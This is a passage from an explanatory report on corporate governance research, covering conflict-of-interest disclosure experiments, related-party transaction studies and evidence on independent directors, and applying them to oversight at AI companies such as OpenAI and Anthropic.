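| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

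Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, but it changed the advisers' behaviour more. Conflicted advisers raised their suggestions by $4 when guessers knew about the conflict, while the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50. The average guess was almost exactly right, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Individual guesses were less accurate than without disclosure, by a statistically significant margin. Guessers also earned about a fifth less and advisers about a quarter more, though these two differences fell just short of statistical significance.

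Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. They may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount their advice. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The advisers knew they were exaggerating. The researchers also paid them for accurate private estimates, and their suggestions exceeded those estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and by $7.10 with it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments by the same researchers on both mechanisms.

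The guessers had trouble ignoring a number once they had seen it. In a separate test, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the suggested numbers still strongly influenced the answers.

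The coin experiment had a flaw, because most students undervalued the jars and inflated advice could bring their guesses closer to the truth by accident. When Cain measured the errors against the estimates of advisers who had no conflict, disclosure still made guesses less accurate. A second experiment, with 261 people, used four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each guesser kept the same adviser for all four houses, and both learned the true prices of some houses along the way. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,000 when they did not disclose their incentive, and $255,000 when they had to write it out by hand under their advice. This time the guessers discounted the advice significantly, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as in the first experiment.

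### Following advice without trusting it

Guessers in those experiments could ignore their advisers without offending anyone in person. In the first experiment in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh met face to face in pairs. One person in each pair recommended one of two dice, which offered different prizes, and the other then chose between them. Die A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Advisers with a conflict won a roll of their own only if the chooser picked die B. The choosers could see all the prizes, so they did not need to rely on the advice.

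The share of choosers who picked the worse die rose from 42% when advisers kept their incentive secret to 76% when advisers disclosed it. Choosers who heard about the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. The researchers compare these choosers to a person facing a beggar, because once both people know that the adviser will gain, turning down the advice feels like refusing a favour.

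A second experiment, with 124 people and prizes worth up to $50, found an even larger effect. Disclosure raised the share choosing the worse die from 30% to 75%. In a third, with 144 people, choosers learned about the conflict either from the adviser or from a private note that the adviser didn't know they had. Of those told by the adviser, 75% chose the worse die, compared with 53% of those who got the note. The pressure also fell when choosers could decide in private or change their minds later.

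These results give Ruiz a reason to leave the meeting, even though Delaware law would let her stay. A company lawyer could explain her stake to the other directors, who would then discuss and vote on the contract without her. The experiments don't show that this would fully solve the problem. After reading the private note, 53% of people chose the worse die. That was no better than the 42% who chose it in the first experiment without any disclosure, although the prizes differed slightly.

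### Giving up a conflict to avoid disclosing it

Advisers in the coin and dice experiments could not refuse the payments that gave them a conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can refuse them. Advisers knew how many dots on a large grid were filled in. The people they advised saw only a small corner of the grid and earned $5 for an estimate within ten dots of the right number.

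In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser had to accept payment for high estimates. Disclosure again made advisers exaggerate more. They overstated the number of dots by an average of 29 without disclosure and 92 with it.

The second experiment, with 101 pairs, let advisers choose between payment for accuracy and a potentially larger payment for a high estimate. The share who took the conflicted payment fell from 63% when nobody would learn of their choice to 33% when they had to disclose it. The share of advisees who estimated correctly rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, mandatory disclosure reduced acceptance of the conflict from 39% to 16%. When disclosure was voluntary, just under a quarter accepted it. All the advisers who refused the conflict chose to say so, which made those who disclosed nothing look suspicious.

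Disclosure worked in these cases by changing which incentives the advisers chose, so the people receiving the advice did not need to get better at detecting bias. On a company board, the same motive might lead a new director to sell shares in a supplier or decline a consulting job. It is less likely to work on a founder whose wealth is mostly in the company's shares, since giving them up would be extremely costly and colleagues already expect founders to own them.

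### How far the results apply to directors

Unlike the students and passers-by in these studies, company directors deal with one another for years, have lawyers, and can demand documents and competing bids. A director who lies to the board risks being sued and losing future board seats. Directors can also hire an adviser with no stake in the deal. Robertson (2011) found that having an unbiased adviser did more than anything else to improve laypeople's decisions. This supports the common practice of giving a special committee its own bankers and lawyers.

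Other researchers have tested whether realistic conditions of this kind make disclosure safer. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, studied penalties for biased advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms offset the harmful effects, but they doubt that these results would hold outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Most conflicted directors probably believe what they say, so their colleagues have no lie to detect. Cain is not a neutral judge of these studies, though, because he helped run the original coin experiment that they qualify.

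Professional training does not guarantee scepticism either. In an experiment reported in *The impact of disclosure level and client incentive on auditors' judgments*, auditors assessed questionable related-party deals in a Chinese setting. Those who received more detailed disclosure thought deliberate misstatement less likely and were less inclined to ask for more evidence. They seem to have taken openness as a sign of honesty. A board could make the same mistake with a chief executive who volunteers a long list of investments.

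Long relationships may also increase the social pressure that Sah and colleagues found between strangers. A director who turns down a chief executive's favoured supplier still has to work with that chief executive afterwards. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to the size of disclosure's effect in a boardroom. Their most useful lesson for boards is that the conflicted person may push harder after disclosing, so colleagues should check the proposal itself as well as discounting that person's opinion.

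### Related-party deals at listed companies

Listed US companies must report their larger related-party transactions, so researchers can study disclosure where much more money is at stake. *Valuation of firms that disclose related party transactions* (Kohlbeck and Mayhew, 2010) covered companies in the 2001 S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US firms. Companies that disclosed such deals had significantly lower market values than those that didn't, and marginally lower returns afterwards. *Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?* (Kohlbeck and Mayhew, 2017) used data for 2001, 2004 and 2007 and found that companies with related-party deals were more likely to correct their published accounts later. Deals with directors, officers and major shareholders accounted for most of this link.

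So investors seem to treat the disclosures as useful warnings. But neither study shows that the deals caused the problems, or that disclosing them changed anyone's behavior. Jorgensen and Morley (2017) suggest in *Discussion of "Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?"* that auditors may examine companies with such deals more closely and so find more errors.

The timing of a deal also seems to matter. *Not All Related Party Transactions (RPTs) Are the Same* (Ryngaert and Thomas, 2012) found no significant link between the total volume of related-party deals and company performance. Deals that began before the other party had a tie to the company were harmless at worst. Deals that began afterwards were associated with lower profitability, and share prices fell significantly when companies first disclosed them. OpenAI's agreements with Helion belong to the second group, since Sam Altman was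 already running OpenAI and chairing Helion when the companies signed the first one. That is a reason to examine them closely, though it doesn't show that they were bad for OpenAI.

A 2006 rule change offers better evidence on whether disclosure alters conduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began requiring companies to describe how they review related-party deals. In *Economic Consequences of Corporate Governance Disclosure*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Hope and Lu compared S&P 1500 companies that began disclosing their review process because of the rule with those that already did so voluntarily. They used data from 2004, 2007 and 2010, excluding financial firms. Companies new to disclosure cut their related-party deals significantly more than the others, especially if their boards had been weak monitors. The return investors demanded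 on their shares also fell.

The rule had a similar effect at founder-led family firms, which after 2006 made fewer related-party deals of the kind that reduced their value (Kohlbeck, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Do related party transactions affect family firm valuations?*). Some of the decline in both studies may reflect a change in reporting rules, however. Jorgensen and Morley note that the SEC raised the reporting threshold from $60,000 to $120,000 in the same year, so smaller deals could have continued without appearing in the filings.

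Some of the largest estimated effects come from Romania. *The Market Reaction to Changes in Disclosure of Related-Party Transaction Rules* (Atanasov, Pop and Pop, 2017) compared companies on the Bucharest Stock Exchange with similar ones on RASDAQ, another Romanian market. When new disclosure rules came in, shares of the Bucharest companies gained 6% to 12% relative to the others. Over the next three years, their market value rose by 20% to 25% relative to the replacement cost of their assets. Disclosure probably had more to correct in Romania than it would in the United States, because insiders in an emerging market could more easily take money from small shareholders.

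A deal can harm a company even when it is disclosed. In *Narcissism, Related-Party Transactions, and the Limits of Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Ahmed and colleagues studied S&P 1500 companies from 2011 to 2022, excluding financial firms and utilities. They scored each chief executive's narcissism by the prominence of their photograph in the annual report and by their pay relative to the next-highest earner. Related-party deals were associated with better company performance under the least narcissistic chief executives and worse performance under the most narcissistic. Strong board oversight reduced the harm. The narcissism measure is crude, since high pay may reflect success. But the study supports the view that disclosure can leave investors unsure whose interests a deal served, and that they often need a capable board to find out.

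### Payments to doctors

*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises research on US laws that made drug companies' payments to doctors public. It reports that after Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and cholesterol-lowering statins, both branded and generic. If publicity had only removed the influence of the companies' money, one might expect doctors to switch from branded drugs to generics. Because prescriptions of both fell, it is hard to know whether patients received better treatment.

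A 2012 federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment, but companies began paying larger amounts to fewer doctors. A study of states whose laws required public posting of payments found that payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose among those who had accepted more.

This pattern in the doctors' payments suggests that some people will accept the embarrassment of disclosure if the sum is big enough, which weakens one argument for disclosure. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that more tempting gifts generally do more damage to a person's reputation, because a paid holiday looks worse than a free pen. If so, disclosure should discourage large payments as well as small ones. An AI executive with hundreds of millions of dollars in a supplier has far more reason than any of these doctors to disclose the interest and keep it.

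### OpenAI's conflict policy

Disclosure to OpenAI's board appears to have failed before Altman's dismissal in 2023. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the directors knew so little about his investments that they could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. OpenAI later adopted stricter policies but did not publish them. As a private company, it was not subject to the SEC's 2006 rule, which requires listed companies to say which related-party deals their policy covers, what standard it sets, who applies it and whether it is in writing.

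On May 8, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman to request a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer or another responsible official. He also asked for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and the company's conflict policies for directors and officers, and set a deadline of May 22. The committee was investigating whether money from nonprofits was inflating the value of companies in which the nonprofits' leaders had stakes. It cited Altman's proposal that OpenAI invest in Helion.

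Altman said that he had not yet reviewed the letter but that OpenAI would respond to the committee's requests for information, according to AllMind's *Sam Altman Defends Himself From Conflict Of Interest Claims At OpenAI Trial*. That promise to answer Congress did not commit OpenAI to publishing the policy. Legislators could use the documents to write new laws, but they could not stop OpenAI from signing a particular contract. Six Republican state attorneys general instead warned the SEC that self-dealing could hurt pension funds and small investors if OpenAI went public, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

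Much of what outsiders know about the interests of OpenAI's leaders came from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Greg Brockman's financial ties to Altman, for example, emerged there. The board may already have known about them, but outsiders could not take them into account until then. Lawsuits are also an unreliable way to inform the public, because they reveal only what the parties choose to dispute and the court allows to become public.

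### What a company must reveal when it goes public

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must make more systematic disclosures. A rule called Item 404(a) requires them to describe deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an officer, a 5% shareholder or any of their immediate family members has a material interest. Mondaq's *Related Party Disclosures* explains that the interest may be indirect and that the rule also covers proposed deals.

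If OpenAI went public, the rule would probably cover its power agreements with Helion, because of Altman's large stake. It might not cover his proposal that OpenAI invest in Helion, because OpenAI turned it down and the rule covers only completed deals and current proposals. Brockman's share of Altman's family fund would not count as a deal with OpenAI, so it would have to be disclosed only if it gave Brockman a material interest in some other transaction. A prospectus could therefore list every reportable deal and still omit a financial tie between the company's two top executives.

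Companies also have some freedom in deciding what counts as material. *The SEC and the Courts' Cooperative Policing of Related Party Transactions* (2015) examines disclosures by fifty of the largest US companies and concludes that the federal rules are so ambiguous that they leave too much room for manipulation. Some other countries rely less on disclosure. Jorgensen and Morley explain that Canada's two main regulators require minority shareholders' approval for certain related-party deals, and that Italy gives a committee of unrelated directors a veto over the largest ones.

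A public offering can reveal a great deal. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement of October 2026, including its financing contracts with several suppliers. Rijo points out in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) that the companies selling Anthropic its computing power are also lending it money and buying its shares. Broadcom, for example, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for the lease of its chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter rather than paying it.

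Since the filing, investors have been able to compare that rate with the cost of other loans and ask whether Anthropic's directors got a good deal from a company that is both its supplier and its lender. But Anthropic blacked out parts of the contracts, including the price of the chips, as SEC rules allow for confidential information that a company considers immaterial. Investors can therefore check the interest rate on the Broadcom notes but not whether the lease itself is expensive.

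Anthropic also withheld the revenue targets in its agreement with Google, and $30 billion of funding can depend on meeting them. Readers of the public filing therefore can't tell how much pressure the targets put on Anthropic's directors. The pressure would be small if Anthropic expects to meet the targets easily, but if it could meet them only by releasing new models quickly, directors would have a strong financial reason not to delay a release over safety concerns.

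## Do independent directors change what companies do?

Disclosing a conflict to a board helps only if some directors are free to act on it, which is partly why companies appoint independent directors. Their share of board seats at large US public companies rose from about 20% in 1950 to about 75% in 2005 (Gordon 2007, *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*). Researchers still disagree about whether this improved company performance. There is stronger evidence that independent directors supervise chief executives more strictly, although this depends on who the directors are and how they were chosen.

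### Why simple comparisons mislead

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) compared 934 of the largest US companies, using results from 1985 to 1995. Companies whose boards were more independent did not perform better. Companies with low profits tended to add independent directors, but the study found no evidence that this helped them.

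Companies tend to add outside directors when they are doing badly, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose independent directors raise a company's return by two percentage points, but only companies four points below average recruit them. Those companies would still be two points below average afterwards, so a simple comparison would make the directors look harmful.

A company's performance also affects how independent its board is. In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary followed US companies from 1920 to 2011 and found that boards became more independent when a new chief executive took over, then less independent the longer that person stayed. The decline was steeper after strong performance. A successful chief executive probably has more say over who joins the board, so some boards full of insiders may look effective only because the company was already doing well.

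In *Board Structure and Monitoring*, Guo and Masulis (2013) point out that directors also choose companies, and that those who care about their reputation may prefer companies that already supervise their managers closely. A researcher could then credit these directors with supervision that was in place before they arrived. Researchers can avoid all these problems by studying board changes that had nothing to do with how the company was doing.

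### Share prices after a sudden death

The sudden death of a director is one such change. *The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) measured how US share prices reacted to these deaths between 1994 and 2007. It covered 229 deaths, including those of 108 independent directors, according to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2011). Share prices fell by 0.85% on average when an independent director died. The average company was worth about $4 billion, so investors valued the loss at roughly $35 million.

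A 2008 draft by Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen suggests that investors valued independence itself, and not just the abilities of the person who died. It used a slightly larger set of deaths and found that share prices did not react significantly when the director was an insider or a "gray" director, meaning an outsider with ties to the company. But Fogel, Ma and Morck, in *Powerful Independent Directors*, found that share values fell significantly only after the deaths of independent directors with powerful positions in social networks. They argue that these directors have better access to information and more credibility when they challenge a chief executive.

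Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, so this evidence is a limited guide to how directors affect safety. If a director had been holding back a profitable but dangerous product, the company's shares might rise on news of that director's death.

### Board rules after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, although 11 of its 14 directors were independent. In response, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees, and the stock exchanges introduced their current rules on independent board majorities and committees in 2003.

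These rules gave researchers something close to an experiment, because most companies already complied and the rest had to change their boards. About 76% had a majority of outside directors in 2000, and 94% did by 2005, according to a 2007 draft by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas. Researchers could compare the two groups. If, for example, profits fell by three points at the companies that had to change and by one point at the others, they would attribute the extra two-point fall to the new directors.

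This reasoning assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the new rules, which may not be true. Guo and Masulis found that the companies without an independent majority were on average smaller, had more room to grow and had more volatile share prices. To account for these differences, they matched each of these companies to others in the same industry that had been about as likely to break the new rules.

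They followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009 to see whether boards became quicker to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. Before the rules, a fall in share performance from the 75th percentile to the 25th raised the chance of dismissal by only 1.5 percentage points at companies without an independent majority. After the rules, this effect grew by 2.4 percentage points more at these companies than at those that had complied all along.

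Some companies already had an independent majority on the board but let insiders sit on the nominating committee, which chooses candidates for the board. Guo and Masulis found that when the rules removed those insiders, dismissals of chief executives became more closely tied to poor results at these companies too, and the change was larger if the chief executive had been on the committee. Independent directors presumably find it easier to confront a chief executive who can't block their renomination.

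### The cost of finding things out

Stricter supervision did not raise profits on average. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) looked at the same period and found that adding outsiders had almost no average effect, because gains at companies that outsiders could easily learn about were cancelled out by losses at companies that were harder to learn about.

In theory, insiders know more about the business but may favour projects that benefit themselves, such as an acquisition that makes their job bigger. Outsiders have less reason to favour such projects, but they may not recognise a bad one, or may block a good one because they don't understand it. The more time or money outsiders need to understand the business, the less a company gains by giving them control.

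Duchin and colleagues could not observe what directors knew, so they used the forecasts of financial analysts. They assumed that a company was easy to understand if many analysts followed it, the analysts agreed with one another, and their forecasts of its earnings turned out to be accurate. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, reports the estimated effects of a ten-point increase in the percentage of independent directors:

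| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies where information was cheapest | Quarter where it was most costly |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3 points higher | 1.7 points lower |
| Market value relative to the replacement cost of assets | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8 points higher | 2.4 points lower |

Tung raises two doubts about these figures. Managers can influence how well analysts understand a company, for instance by giving them better guidance on earnings, so the measure partly reflects the managers' own choices. Directors, unlike analysts, can also see internal documents and question staff, so a company that investors find hard to understand may be clear to its board.

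Both doubts matter for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Much of what their boards need to know is hard to learn, such as how an unreleased model behaves, whether tests of it are reliable and what the next model will be able to do. An analyst who forecasts next quarter's revenue correctly may know nothing about whether a model is safe. Yet a large AI company would count as easy to understand by this measure if dozens of analysts followed it once its shares were listed.

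Directors of an AI company can get information more easily if they have the authority to hire their own technical staff, commission outside tests or speak to researchers without the chief executive present. Choosing directors with impressive careers may be less useful. Duchin and colleagues found that directors' financial expertise, academic posts or executive jobs elsewhere made no significant difference to company performance, though none of these is the same as knowing the company's technology.

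The losses in the table are losses to shareholders. If poorly informed directors delay a product out of caution, profits fall, but people outside the company may be safer. They may also be no safer, because directors who can't tell a good project from a bad one will probably also struggle to recognize a dangerous model.

### Pay, accounts and workplace injuries

Independent directors seem to affect particular decisions more clearly than they affect profits. Rodrigues (2008) offers a reason in *The Fetishization of Independence*. She argues that independent directors are useful only where a conflict exists, because they work part-time, have limited contact with the company and have no special talent for running it. The decision to dismiss a chief executive fits her argument well, since nobody has a stronger interest in it than the chief executive.

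Researchers disagree about whether independent boards reduce chief executives' pay. Chhaochharia and Grinstein concluded in 2009 that the post-Enron rules had reduced it. Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan re-examined those results a year later and found no effect from independent boards. They also found that pay rose at companies that had to make their pay committees fully independent. Guo and Masulis note that higher pay need not mean weak supervision, because chief executives may ask for more money to work under a board that is quicker to dismiss them.

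Managers also have a private interest in the accounts, because they can earn larger bonuses by making profits look better than they are. Earlier research that Tung cites found less of this manipulation at companies with independent audit committees. *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) looked at companies where most of the independent directors served on at least two of the board's three main committees. These companies manipulated their earnings less, overpaid their chief executives less and were more likely to dismiss them for poor results. But their boards gave significantly weaker advice on strategy. Directors who spend more time checking on managers have less time to advise them.

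The research closest to AI safety concerns accidents at work. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (Guo and Wang, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) compares companies that had to adopt an independent majority under the 2003 stock exchange rules with other companies, using injury data from 1996 to 2008. The rate of injury and illness at the companies that had to change fell by 9% of the sample average, relative to the others. Their chance of breaking federal safety standards fell by 17% of its average. They also spent more on safety, and more of them tied the chief executive's pay to it.

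So independent directors can protect people who don't own shares. Guo and Wang attribute this to shareholders' interests rather than concern for workers. They argue that managers had been spending less on safety than shareholders would have wanted, and that independent directors, whose careers depend on shareholders, corrected this. The gains came almost entirely at companies where long-term, employee-friendly investment funds owned more than the usual share. They were also larger where the company faced more press coverage or a higher risk of lawsuits over its treatment of workers.

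An AI company's directors would feel less of this pressure. Injuries happen every year, and companies and regulators count them, so directors can see whether a safety programme works. A catastrophe caused by an AI model might have no precedent, so directors would have no annual rate to bring down. For the pressure to have an effect, investors would also have to want more safety spending than managers were already providing. The study is some reason to hope that independent directors improve safety where accidents cost shareholders money, but much less reason where most of the harm would fall on other people.

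### Friends of the chief executive

Stock exchanges judge a director's independence mainly by financial, employment and family ties. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, added social ties. They studied the boards of 100 of the largest US companies from 1996 to 2005 and checked whether directors had any of five ties to the chief executive: attending the same university at about the same time, military service, or a shared home region, academic discipline or industry. They treated a director with two or more of these ties as socially dependent.

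By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did when the directors also had to be socially independent. Boards that were independent only in the usual sense paid their chief executives about as much as boards with no independent majority. Boards that were also socially independent paid $3.3 million less, about a quarter of the average package of $12.8 million, and were more likely to replace the chief executive.

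Hwang and Kim found that the chief executives' extra pay went with worse results in later years. This makes weak supervision a likelier explanation than the alternative they tested, that a complicated company might need both a well-paid chief executive and a friendly board that gives good advice. Tung's main reservation is that Hwang and Kim did not account for some other influences on pay, such as whether the chief executive had helped choose the directors.

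AI companies would have trouble applying a test like this. A director and a chief executive who are both AI researchers may share an academic discipline and an industry, and those two ties are enough for the director to count as socially dependent. As with financial ties, the test would often rule out the people best able to evaluate a model. Tung doubts that any list of forbidden ties could work, and suggests that judges look at each case after the fact.

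In 2003, a Delaware judge refused to treat a committee of two Stanford professors as independent. The software company Oracle had asked the committee to decide whether a lawsuit against some of the company's directors should go ahead. One of those directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught a member of the committee. Another had directed millions of dollars in donations to the university, and Oracle's chief executive, who had also given millions, was considering giving more. Tung notes that the committee's members could still have passed the New York Stock Exchange's independence test.

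Gifts may influence directors in less prominent cases too. According to *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence*, chief executives receive more excess pay when their company donates to charities connected to members of the pay committee, even though those members receive none of the donated money.

A chief executive who loses influence over the board may seek it among senior managers instead. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that after regulators made boards more independent, chief executives had more personal connections among their senior managers. This did not happen at companies whose added independent directors had social ties to the chief executive. A board that depends on those managers for information could become formally more independent and still hear mostly from the chief executive's allies.

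### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Directors may also feel loyal to the chief executive who was in office when they were appointed. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) calls directors "co-opted" if they joined after the chief executive took office. In its sample of large, medium-sized and small US companies from 1996 to 2010, 47% of the average board was co-opted, and only 35% were independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office.

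When the share of co-opted directors, those who had joined under the current chief executive, rose by a sizeable amount (one standard deviation), the link between poor results and the chief executive's dismissal weakened by about two-thirds. The chief executive's pay rose without becoming more dependent on performance, and the company invested more in physical assets such as buildings and equipment. Co-opted directors who counted as independent showed the same pattern as other co-opted directors. Once the researchers accounted for co-option, the usual measure of board independence explained little.

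These results depend on a rough measure of dismissal. Coles and colleagues assumed that any chief executive who left before age 60 had been forced out. Co-option also rises automatically the longer a chief executive stays, but the results held when they checked for that. The research on sudden deaths is consistent with these results, as Nguyen and Nielsen reported in 2009 that share prices fell less when the director who died had joined under the current chief executive.

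Companies that had to meet the post-Enron rules often appointed new independent directors, all of whom joined under the sitting chief executive. The rules therefore increased both independence and co-option. Coles and colleagues used this to test whether co-option weakens supervision, and their results mostly suggest that it does. Guo and Masulis, studying the same rules, found that supervision became stricter overall. Both findings can be right if a new independent director is stricter than the insider he or she replaces, but more lenient than an independent director who helped to hire the chief executive.

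Co-option uses a director's date of arrival as a proxy for what matters, the chief executive's influence over the appointment. It is a poor guide at a company that its founder still runs, because almost everyone else on the board joined after the founder. It would also classify a director chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as co-opted, although the trustees, not the chief executive, made the choice.

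### How often directors disagree

Boards rarely let outsiders watch them work, so most researchers have to infer what directors do from what happens to the company. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's *What do Boards Really Do?* instead uses detailed minutes of meetings at companies in which the Israeli government held a controlling stake. The minutes came from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009, according to a summary of the same title by NBER, the research organisation that circulated the paper.

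Supervision accounted for 67% of the issues the boards discussed. They disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3% of issues. Managers presented a single option on 99% of issues. A director with only one proposal to consider can accept it, reject it or ask for more work, but can't easily choose a better one.

The directors asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative on another 8%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive. Directors can also have influence without openly disagreeing, if managers drop proposals they expect the board to refuse, but the minutes can't show how often that happened. Boards of state-controlled companies may also behave differently from those of private companies, where a chief executive might have more power over who stays on the board.

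*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) examined how individual independent directors voted at Chinese public companies from 2004 to 2012. It compared members of the same board voting on the same proposals, so differences between companies could not explain the results. Directors with more reason to worry about their careers, judging by their age and reputation, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later obtained more board seats, and regulators were less likely to punish them.

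Those rewards may not last. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* reports that vigilant directors in China tend to lose board seats in the long run, perhaps because companies prefer directors who cause less trouble. Fear of punishment also seems to make directors more willing to oppose management. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* reports that Chinese directors were more likely to vote against management after a regulator penalised an acquaintance from another board for negligence, and that the effect lasted a long time.

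Jiang and colleagues found that dissent improved companies mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators took it as a sign that something was wrong and reacted. At an AI company that keeps its board votes private, a director who loses a vote on safety can't alert anyone this way. Resigning would attract attention, but it would also remove the one director who had objected.

### What researchers still dispute

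Bowen and Taillard (2025) note in *Revisiting board independence mandates* that companies could comply with the post-Enron rules in two ways. Some had to replace insiders with new people. Others could keep the same board because they had directors who qualified as independent under the new definition, such as former employees who had left long enough before.

Return on assets at the companies that had to replace directors fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to the companies that could relabel them. Overheads rose and employees became less productive. Bowen and Taillard conclude that former employees had been contributing knowledge of how the business worked, and that boards before the rules had on average struck a reasonable balance between supervision and advice. They ruled out co-option and the upheaval of changing directors as explanations for the decline.

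The two studies made different comparisons, so this result is not necessarily worse for independent directors than the earlier finding of no average effect. Duchin and colleagues compared companies that had to change with companies that already complied. Bowen and Taillard compared two groups that both fell short of the rules, only one of which lost its insiders. Their result therefore mainly reflects the harm from losing people who know the company. An AI company might avoid some of that harm by recruiting its former researchers once enough time has passed for them to count as independent.

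High-technology companies may suffer more from losing such people. Tosun's *Changes in Corporate Governance* found that profitability and sales growth fell at companies that had to add independent directors, and fell further at those in high-technology industries or with heavy research spending. But Bhagat and Bolton's *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (2013) found that board independence was negatively correlated with operating performance before 2002 and positively correlated afterwards. A correlation can't show that the rules caused the improvement, but it makes it harder to argue that independent boards always hurt performance.

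Evidence from other countries is more favourable. Han, Kim and Park (2025), in *Real Effects of Board Reforms*, found that national reforms meant to make boards more independent led companies to raise more outside money and invest more. They suggest that investors trusted the boards to look after their money. At an AI company, this trust would also have a drawback, because it would make it easier to pay for faster development.

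Most of this research covers established, listed companies, which have little in common with AI start-ups. *The Performance Effects of Independent Directors* (Arnoldi, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) examines 5,183 new Danish businesses between 2015 and 2020. Performance improved with the percentage of independent directors up to a point, then declined. A young company may benefit from a few outsiders' fresh advice but do worse if most of the board has to learn the business from scratch.

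Researchers also draw different conclusions from the literature as a whole. *A survey of recent evidence on boards of directors and CEO incentives*, published by ECGI, a network of governance scholars, concludes that independence gives managers better incentives and makes shareholders richer. *How important is corporate governance?*, from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, describes a study that used machine learning to test how well governance measures predict what happens to companies. The results were discouraging for people who hope to improve performance through governance. One tentative explanation is that the features researchers usually measure matter less than they had believed.

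## Can independent directors check a founder who controls the company?

Most research on independent directors covers companies with many small owners, where directors mainly have to restrain the chief executive. In a company with a controlling stockholder, directors have to restrain an owner who has enough votes or influence to decide who sits on the board.

Founders often keep control by giving themselves shares with extra votes. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Since 1980, shares in technology companies with this structure have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founders' control may have helped, or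 investors may accept it only from the most promising companies. Either way, the other shareholders are still at risk when the founder wants the company to do a deal with him.

### Directors who owe their seats to the controller

In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) attribute the difficulty of checking a controller to how directors are elected. In a company without a controller, the stockholders who would lose from a bad deal elect the board. In a controlled company, directors need the controller's support to join the board and to stay on it. The other stockholders can't remove a director who fails them or keep one who defends them.

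A controller rarely needs to threaten directors, because they know the controller decides whether they are reappointed, and they often feel grateful for having been chosen. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, compared a controller to "an 800-pound gorilla" who wants the rest of the bananas, and the independent directors to "little chimpanzees". Threats do happen, though, and at the fruit company Dole, the controlling stockholder and one of his executives forced out an outside director who had opposed his plan for the company to buy back shares.

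Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that integrity and legal duties also influence directors. They cite studies from Korea, Taiwan, India and China suggesting that independent directors can raise share values at controlled companies. So these directors probably provide some protection, but courts have less reason to trust their approval when the controller's interests differ sharply from everyone else's.

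Directors may also hope for future rewards. Lin (2021) found that controllers give nominally independent directors senior jobs and board seats at their other companies. The chance of such a reward depends on how many companies the controller runs and how much he decides alone. By both measures, a director who gets along with Elon Musk has a better chance than one who gets along with a founder who runs a single company.

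### Letting the other stockholders choose

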